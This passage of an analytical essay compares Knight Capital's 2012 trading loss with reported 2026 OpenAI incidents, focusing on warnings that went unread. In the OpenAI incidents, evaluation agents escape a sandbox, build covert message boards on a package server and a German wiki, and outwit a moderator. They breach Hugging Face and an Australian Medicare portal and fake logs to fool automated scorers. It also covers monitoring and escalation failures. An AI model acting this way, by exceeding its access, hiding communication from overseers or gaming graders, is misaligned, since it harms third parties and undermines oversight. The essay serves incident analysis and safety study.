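The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things much worse, because those servers still held Power Peg and now ran it too. Allspaw pointed out that returning to the last working version is an ordinary response when trouble follows a change. But emails in the firm's inboxes mentioned Power Peg, and if the team had taken them into account, it might have suspected that function before reactivating it on seven more servers.

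The four questions have different answers for the two warnings.

| Question | The 97 emails | The growing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Did a system record the event? | Yes, from about 8:01 a.m. | Yes, though PMON's reports were delayed and inaccurate |
| Did anyone read the record? | Generally not when the emails arrived | Yes, senior staff did at the opening |
| Did the reader see a warning in it? | The order mentions nobody who did | Apparently, but staff could not quickly find the source |
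| Did the warning reach someone who could stop the work? | There is no sign that it did | Probably, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router |

The second warning therefore got further than the first, but Knight did not decide to stop at that point. The SEC's order does not identify who had the authority to do so. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident and relied on its technology team to deal with the problem in live trading.

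### Nobody's job and no automatic stop

No procedure at Knight made anyone responsible for the emails, and its order router, SMARS, had no automatic stop. Fixing either problem could have prevented most of the loss. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order, and the firm's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that limit.

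Someone responsible for the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to act before trading began, but would have had to understand them. An automatic limit would have taken effect only after that, but it would have worked even if nobody understood the fault.

Automatic stops can also do harm. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) examines the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Many trading programs paused themselves as a precaution, which helped to drain the market of buyers and sellers and made the disruption worse. This is a reason to design stops carefully, but it is a weak defence of Knight, because its router was sending orders that nobody wanted. The trading firms that Min and Borch interviewed between 2017 and 2020 generally had "kill switches" that could cancel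 all their outstanding orders at once.

The missing stop had organizational causes too. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, and groups other than the one running SMARS had written procedures for installing code, but Knight had applied neither to SMARS. In October 2011 another Knight desk had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

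The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders. Knight's compliance department, working with business and technology staff, listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that Knight complied. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS, the firm's order router, malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just to confirm that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certification after receiving a report in which eight senior employees gave similar assurances. All of them believed that the firm complied.

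Allspaw's warning about hindsight is less persuasive for Knight's risk controls than for the emails. A reader who signed as JC replied to his post that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance. Allspaw correctly answered that the rule left each firm to decide what limits were "appropriate". But Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block an order, so the question of the right level hardly matters.

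Only part of the Knight case is structural secrecy. The reviews resemble NASA's briefings, since each level received assurances that barely covered what nobody had examined. But some NASA engineers knew about the flaw in the joint, whereas nobody at Knight appears to have known that Power Peg could no longer stop. The emails are a closer match because the firm had the information but no arrangement for using it. This finding is provisional because it depends on who received the emails. If the recipients were the engineers who maintained SMARS, no departmental boundary kept the warning from them, and the problem was a missing rule or a habit of ignoring routine mail. If they worked elsewhere, they may have had no reason to know what Power Peg was.

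### From a trading router to an AI agent

A company that runs AI agents could easily repeat Knight's failure with the emails. If a monitor posts suspicious runs to a shared channel and nobody is assigned to open them, the company has a record of its warnings but no working alert. Leftover access is a similar danger. In the invented example above, the saved login in the wholesaler's shared folder resembles Power Peg, since nobody intended the agent to use it and nobody had removed it. Knight's attempted repair is also a reason to pause a misbehaving system before changing it.

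The comparison is weaker in other respects because Power Peg followed fixed rules. It handled every flagged order the same way, so all 97 emails had one cause, and understanding one email would have been enough. An agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task, so a person who has understood one log can't assume the next is similar. Assigning an owner to every alert would therefore mean more reading at a company that uses agents than it would have at Knight.

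Power Peg also did not try to get around obstacles. If Knight had connected its limits to the router, the orders would have stopped there. An agent that is refused may try another route, as the wholesaler's agent did when a supplier's site turned it away. A limit on an agent has to cover routes that its designers did not foresee, and the agent must not be able to change it. Most trading algorithms carry out instructions that people wrote, but some are closer to agents. Min and Borch also studied a London firm, Tyler Capital, whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies.

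Knight's system at least labelled its fault as an error. The most serious step in the log of the wholesaler's agent was signing in to the customer portal with a borrowed login, which produced no error message because it succeeded. An employee assigned to review only errors would have seen the supplier's refusal and missed the login.

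## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, April to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it, and OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Unlike the Knight Capital staff who received warning emails and generally did not read them, some OpenAI employees had noticed the agents' improvised message board and forbidden internet use more than six weeks before the breach.

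Most of what is public comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report contains a table of events and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information from their text. Their investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the account of which employees saw what rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements, some of which are unflattering to the company.

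### A sandbox with a shared server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. It wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from helping with hacking. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

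Agents in sandboxes needed to install software, which OpenAI supplied through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. OpenAI gave many research sandboxes the same login, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave text on the server for each other to find.

Many of the agents were stuck. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

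OpenAI described the agents' activity at Hugging Face as a search for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents on the board had already worked out a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to read their logs and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Much of their effort went into deceiving a check that OpenAI had not installed.

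### Who noticed what before the breach

The earliest known trace is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. OpenAI lists it in its table of events without describing the task behind it, and begins its narrative on 8 May, when an agent that could not open some linked documents accidentally left a file on the server. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. Eastland's Bloomberg article *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* covers a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to the article, OpenAI did not detect the first message at the time, and one of the tasks lacked a file because OpenAI's team had forgotten to upload it.

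By 26 May agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet. Around the same time, OpenAI wrote, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and saw "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI did not name the team, say whom it told, or describe any response. The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* concluded that the team took no decisive action, which is a reasonable inference, since the agents kept using the board for weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw the escapes in late May and let the evaluation run. This seems to merge two events, because the only such decision in OpenAI's account came a month later.

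On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated this alert as one of the main missed warnings. Agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory on 26 June, but the responders apparently did not discover that until July.

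Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorized user account and other evidence that someone had taken control of the server. They shut it down, preserved its storage, revoked logins and replaced the server with a rebuilt version. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

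OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, had written in an August post on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". Press reports of the Black Hat talk are hard to reconcile with these statements. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI cleared the message board after the outage and believed it had fixed the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* reported that OpenAI discovered the board on 4 July, when it already held hundreds of thousands of messages.

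Both versions could be true. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that switching to a fresh server erased the messages, so the company may have cleared the board without its security leaders knowing it existed. Or the responders doing the repair may have known about the board and not reported it to them.

### The breach and the matching credentials

The repair held for less than a day after testing resumed. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's table lists the first successful connection to the outside internet at 00:06 on 8 July. By that afternoon agents had set up a new message board. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

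On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' working logins exposed on a public page and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents gained deep access to Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and source code. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI and that none did.

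Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The disclosure attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but did not identify whose they were, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

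At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity involving Artifactory. More than five and a half hours later, at 17:37, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI stored in the cloud and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI had not yet connected any of this with Hugging Face.

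The link between the agents and the Hugging Face breach emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlighted the week OpenAI had spent unaware of the breach.

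During this week, the record of the breach was split between two organizations. OpenAI had complete logs of the agents' runs but did not know that Hugging Face was the victim, while Hugging Face had detailed evidence of the attack but apparently did not know who the attacker was. They made the connection within a day once somebody compared their lists of credentials. Hugging Face may have been able to make it sooner, because its evidence included OpenAI's server name, but OpenAI did not say when Hugging Face had noticed the name or whether an outsider would have recognized it.

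### What the training logs contained

After the breach OpenAI went back through its logs. It used its latest research techniques to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. The review found three trends in the training that produced the model behind most of the attack:

- Cheating became more common. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in the saved history of a software project.
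- Agents increasingly probed parts of their computing environment that they had no business touching. OpenAI reported this for one of the training runs.
- The rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant in the one run where OpenAI measured it, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they should not have had, rose sharply.

Training encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. The scoring program did not distinguish copying from honest success, so training made copying more likely.

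These findings make the missed discovery of late May more serious than it first appears. OpenAI wrote that the agents that built the new message board on 8 July ran on a model whose training overlapped with the period when the old board and the route to the internet were open. By 5 July the agents had learned to look for a shared channel and a way out. Rebuilding the server closed one hole in it but did not remove that tendency from the model.

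OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought. It wrote that these efforts had focused on employees' use of its most capable models for coding and less on research work, but it gave no reason. One plausible reason is that a coding agent works on the company's real software, while a sandboxed run seems harmless. The need to test models without safeguards does not explain the choice, because a monitor that only reads the log and alerts a person would not have changed a model's score, although a filter that blocks hacking requests would have spoiled the measurement.

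As a result, the agents with the fewest restrictions also had the least supervision of their reasoning. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to research runs and set rules for paging staff at any hour.

### How long the reading would have taken

One person could not have read everything the agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. At 30 seconds an item, 70,000 items would take about 583 hours to read, or almost 15 weeks of full-time work. Keeping pace with the agents would have required nearly five people reading at all times, or a staff of about twenty working normal shifts with days off.

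Thirty seconds is also an optimistic estimate. About 6,000 of the items were files, and many messages were strings of capital letters and private abbreviations that the investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context.

The agents' own logs were far longer. The investigators had about 1,300 of them, most very long and often many millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Even if each log held only one million tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take around 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years.

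Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. The investigators also thought that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could have made the attackers look more innocent than they were. They concluded that they understood this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

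They also found that about 7 percent of the logs contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes they found were obvious small-scale tests, and the reasoning they saw behind such tampering was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record, but neither document explains the difference. A careful reader in July would probably not have been misled, because the agents were open about their plans in their chains of thought.

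The agents produced too much for anyone to follow everything they did, but that does not explain why OpenAI's security leaders were unaware of the board, since they could have learned of it from a single message. Even a small sample would have revealed the attack, but nobody had been assigned to look. The investigators estimated that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face. If someone had opened ten messages at random at that point, the chance that none of them concerned the attack would have been about one in 10,000, and reading them would have taken five minutes. The messages' odd style might have hidden their meaning from a casual reader, but the name of another company in so many of them would have been a reason to ask.

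### The hindsight objection

Warnings in logs are easier to find after a disaster, when people know where to look. In May and June, OpenAI's staff did not know that a breach was coming, and they had plenty of other things to attend to. Stuckey wrote of his own team that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now". OpenAI acknowledged that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its review of past runs also benefited from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the search using what it had learned from the incident.

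TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* covers a lawsuit in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but chose to run them in a flawed test environment without enough supervision.

One way to test the objection is to ask what each signal would have meant to someone who knew nothing about July. A signal was specific if it broke a rule or expectation OpenAI already had and pointed to a particular run or server that somebody could shut down.

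| Date | What had come up | Was it specific at the time? | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | A stray file on the package server | No | Nothing that it has reported |
| 12 May | A note from one isolated agent to others | Yes, but only to someone who read it | Nothing, because nobody detected it |
| About 26 May | A team's sighting of the board and of forbidden internet access | Yes | It has not said |
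| 27 June | An alert traced to one test, its message board and its movement across the network | Yes | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Signs of a takeover of the package server | Yes about the server, less so about the agents' cooperation | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack by AI agents | Only partly, since many organizations run agents | Asked whether its own data was affected |
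| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Not until staff investigated | Stopped the runs the same day |

The objection holds for the file of 20 April, and largely for the growing severity of communication during training, a pattern few people would have thought to measure. It is weaker for cheating, which OpenAI has studied for a decade. It fails for the sightings of late May and 27 June. The internet access was forbidden when the team saw it, and by the end of the June investigation responders knew which test was involved, which server its agents were misusing and what they were using it for. Nobody needed to foresee the Hugging Face breach to see that agents were communicating when they should have been isolated.

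A better defence of the June decision, which OpenAI has not made, is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a security responder may have taken a network scan for an agent doing its job a little too broadly. The run was also inside a research environment, where the worst plausible outcome might have seemed to be a spoiled test. But a test of isolated agents is already spoiled if the agents are sharing notes, so letting the run continue would have protected little.

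OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled, and we can't judge the staff fairly without that number. If the alert of 27 June was the only one of its kind that month, dismissing it was a serious error. If responders had already traced dozens of alerts to misbehaving agents and seen no harm result, the decision looks more like normalization of deviance, as with NASA's O-rings. The debate on the eve of the Challenger launch lacked similar information, because nobody brought up the flights without O-ring damage.

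OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point in the recording where the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but a replay of one known attack does not show how many harmless runs would set off the same alert.

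It is also uncertain whether stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the breach. OpenAI paused its tests after the outage, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. A pause would have helped only if people had used it to work out why the agents kept trying to leave.

The breach was foreseeable in a narrower sense than the lawsuit suggests. By 7 July, employees in different parts of OpenAI together knew enough to expect that the agents would try to leave the sandbox again, but they had little reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The logs did contain a precedent from 26 May, when agents doing unrelated research used exposed logins to create a repository on Hugging Face's site, but OpenAI has not reported that anyone noticed it at the time.

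### Reading, interpretation and escalation

The incident was several failures in a row, and they had different causes.

The first messages in May and the 70,000 items in July were failures to read existing logs. OpenAI had monitors that could read them but mostly used those monitors for other work. Structural secrecy fits this gap to the extent that it followed the division between employees' coding and research runs. The gap could equally have come from a decision to save money or an assumption that the sandbox would hold. We cannot tell from OpenAI's account which explanation is right.

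On 27 June, people read the alert, investigated it and correctly described what the agents were doing, but wrongly judged that it did not matter enough to stop the run. The response to the outage went wrong in a similar way, because OpenAI treated the takeover mainly as a security flaw in JFrog's product. It rightly fixed the flaw and reported it promptly. But the flaw was only the means the agents had used, and OpenAI gave no sign that anyone had asked what the agents would do on a repaired server.

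Specialization probably contributed to both misjudgements. OpenAI wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take experts from several teams, including people who study alignment and people who run the later stages of training. Someone who works on training would have been more likely to see the message board as a learned habit that would come back. OpenAI has not said whether it consulted such a person on 27 June or 5 July. The entry for the booster joint on NASA's list of critical items posed the same difficulty.

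The clearest case of structural secrecy is the failure to escalate between 27 June and 6 July. The on-call staff had the responders' finding about the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response, who could have kept the tests closed, did not. Perhaps only one or two levels of management separated the two groups, and what blocked the information is still unknown. OpenAI has promised new rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and on who may pause the work, which suggests that the old rules were unclear on both points. When a reporter asked why employees who knew of the board had not told Stuckey and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that, with the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

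There is no evidence that anyone hid the board on purpose, but there is very little evidence about what the employees thought. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Allspaw made a similar complaint about the SEC's order on Knight. We know what the on-call staff decided on 27 June, but not what they believed, what they wrote down, or whether they had the authority to stop the run themselves. OpenAI said it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, and that review could answer these questions if the company publishes it.

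On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of the article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the company added no new security measures. The Times had seen the emails, but the claim that no measures were added comes from the two employees, whom it did not name.

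If the report is accurate, structural secrecy does not explain this part of the story, because the people with authority received a clear warning and put the schedule first. Perrow thought Vaughan had neglected this kind of explanation in her account of NASA. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, has made a related criticism. He described the company's approach as reactive, fixing problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

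The emails were about weak monitoring in general and, as far as the published extract shows, did not mention the message board. So the executives could have ignored the warning about monitoring without ever receiving one about the board. But they had less excuse for not knowing about the board than NASA's senior managers had for not knowing about the O-ring dispute. Employees had told them that nobody was watching the tests properly, so they had a reason not to be reassured by the absence of bad news.

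## The German wiki and the Australian Medicare portal

In May and June 2026, OpenAI also had agents looking up facts on the web in exercises unrelated to hacking. Many of them used an old German wiki to pass each other notes, and one broke into a statistics portal run by the Australian government. The message board behind the Hugging Face breach was on OpenAI's own server, where outsiders couldn't see it, but the wiki and the portal belonged to other people, who had their own records and could have raised the alarm.

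### Thousands of posts on a dormant site

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents that found it were working on timed research tasks with several rounds of questions. OpenAI had given them read-only access to the web, but a quirk of old wiki software let them write to the site anyway. They used the pages to share answers, links and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

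*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first test edits, on another wiki's practice page, to 11 May. The agents reached DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and began deleting them as spam. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits, more than one a minute. On 19 June one of them worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and pointed the others to a backup page whose name began with three Zs.

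Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that all 18,000 of the agents' messages were on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE reported that roughly 17,000 were on DseWiki and the rest were on sites such as Uncyclopedia, a parody encyclopedia.

The moderator therefore read the record within ten days and saw that something was wrong, but apparently took it for ordinary vandalism. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". A moderator who believed the names could have written to OpenAI, but anybody can invent a username. Reuters could not reach the site's operator, so we don't know whether the operator tried to contact the company.

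### What OpenAI knew in June

The wiki's records also contain the best evidence of when OpenAI found out. On 21 June somebody using OpenAI's own network in San Francisco visited the site and browsed it the way a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a short burst on another topic on 1 and 2 July. The researchers who later found the posts inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The tasks might have ended then by coincidence, but the timing makes the researchers' explanation more likely. OpenAI has since accepted that the agents were its own. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its public statement what it had known or when.

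TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argued that outsiders with a search engine had done what OpenAI's monitoring could not. That is too harsh if the visit of 21 June was what it appears to be, because someone at OpenAI had noticed, with or without a monitor's help. But the discovery does not seem to have been shared widely. Six days later, OpenAI's security responders traced an alert to the hacking test and found its agents using a message board, and the on-call staff let the run continue. If those staff had known that colleagues had just stopped other agents from doing much the same on a public website, they would have had reason to suspect that the behaviour was a tendency of the models and not specific to one test.

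Outsiders discovered the posts in late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of site agents might be able to post to, and it put the software behind DseWiki near the top of its list of wikis. With two colleagues, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. Seetharaman and Satter reported the findings for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Volunteers soon found more sites, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) and Fortune (2026) described.

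### A research question or a security incident

OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and attributed its silence to how it had classified the agents' behaviour. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote on X. It saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

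An event classified as a security incident goes to responders, who contain the problem, contact the affected organization and usually prepare a public statement. OpenAI took this route with Hugging Face and announced its role a day after making the connection. An event classified as a research finding goes to researchers, who may describe it in a paper or in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. A system card reports kinds of behaviour and need not mention any particular event, and the process of writing one doesn't include contacting website owners. On 9 September, 80 days after the visit from OpenAI's network, Reuters quoted Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, as saying that OpenAI had not been in touch. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

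The classification also determined what later investigators looked at. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers what happened "during internal cybersecurity evaluations" in July. The agents on the wiki were doing web research, and a spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that their activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report. The three outside investigators could not cover the wiki activity either. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of them, listed the earlier incidents in training as out of scope, along with OpenAI's own investigation process.

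The agents did nearly the same thing in both incidents. They were supposed to work alone, but they built a shared message board and used it to cheat. The two exercises had unrelated purposes, however, and OpenAI classified the incidents by purpose. That classification limited who heard about the wiki, just as fewer people at NASA heard about O-ring erosion because the booster project did not class it as an anomaly.

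OpenAI's distinction has some merit. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the European code OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, and that a disused wiki full of agents' posts does not fit either category neatly. But the case was harder to classify than OpenAI's account suggests. The agents altered someone else's website and made backup pages to defeat the moderator. They also tried to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, called a hacking attempt, though OpenAI disputed that description. Since the category was open to argument, it matters who classified the episode and whether they knew that nobody outside would hear of it as a result.

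### The footnote in the letter to Congress

Members of Congress had asked OpenAI about other incidents almost four weeks before the Reuters story. In a letter of 10 August, Casar (2026), a Democrat from Texas, and 28 colleagues sent the company 23 questions. They asked whether agents had taken actions affecting other companies "in similar ways", such as breaching internal systems, and OpenAI could have answered that a public wiki did not count. In a question that plainly covered the wiki, they also asked how many times in the past year an internally used model had acted outside its authorized boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government body, affected third party or the public.

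OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and quoted from a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". He complained that OpenAI had declined to describe or count these activities, and he listed the question about authorized boundaries as unanswered.

The footnote exists, at least as Casar quoted it, but it does not disclose the wiki. The dates fit the wiki, but they also fit the agents' escape to the internet on 26 May and the scanning of OpenAI's network on 27 June, which the company had described in its technical report five days earlier. A reader who had never heard of DseWiki could not have learned of it from the footnote. Whoever drafted the reply knew that the trouble had started before July, but may or may not have known about the wiki.

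### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and researchers use its statistics portal to look up aggregated figures. On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia), during the wiki's busiest week, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

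The damage was small. OpenAI said that the information was aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and described the agent's contact with three other government sites as normal. The second claim now looks doubtful, because one of those three sites was the Institute, where the agent had tried to get non-public data. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

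OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, each held part of the record. OpenAI's log was detailed enough for the company to tell the Australians, almost three months later, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. On 18 September, Services Australia staff were still going through their own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. The agency could evidently use its logs once it knew what to look for, but nobody there had noticed the intrusion in June. Albanese promised that an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered"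 without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI found the run only because the Hugging Face breach had led it to review its old logs. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, about three weeks after the company learned of that breach. The review covered billions of runs, and by October OpenAI's models were working through about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few companies would routinely pay that much. But OpenAI could have read a far smaller set of logs in June if the people who visited the wiki had asked what other agents on web research were doing that week.

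### Where the delay came from

| Period (Australian time) | Length | Who knew | What held the news up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody | Neither organization had spotted the intrusion in its logs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI wanted to establish more facts |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Nobody in the Australian government | OpenAI's email sat unread |
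| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia, then others one by one | Staff checked the report and rated its impact "low" |

The second period could be slightly longer, because OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported only that the company learned of it in August.

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security weaknesses. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the agency's cybersecurity team found it on Friday afternoon, during what the documents call a daily sweep of the inbox. The email reported a "security vulnerability", and the staff treated it as one. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming the weakness, then escalated it as low impact. On the Tuesday they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the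 government's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

This was a reasonable response to a weakness in an old statistics website. But the email also reported that an American company's AI agent had already used the weakness without anyone's permission, which a rating of technical impact does not capture. The minister responsible for Services Australia learned of the incident through her advisers on 17 September, after the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, had arranged to mention it at a regular catch-up meeting. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute were told two days later. When the minister's staff asked McDonald whether he had involved the Institute, he replied that the early effort had gone into verification and mitigation.

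OpenAI was therefore not the only organization where a message's label influenced who read it and how soon. Labels also mattered to the police, who opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted a review's recommendations on mandatory reporting. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, these would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, so the choice between the two labels would matter less.

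### Structural secrecy or chosen silence

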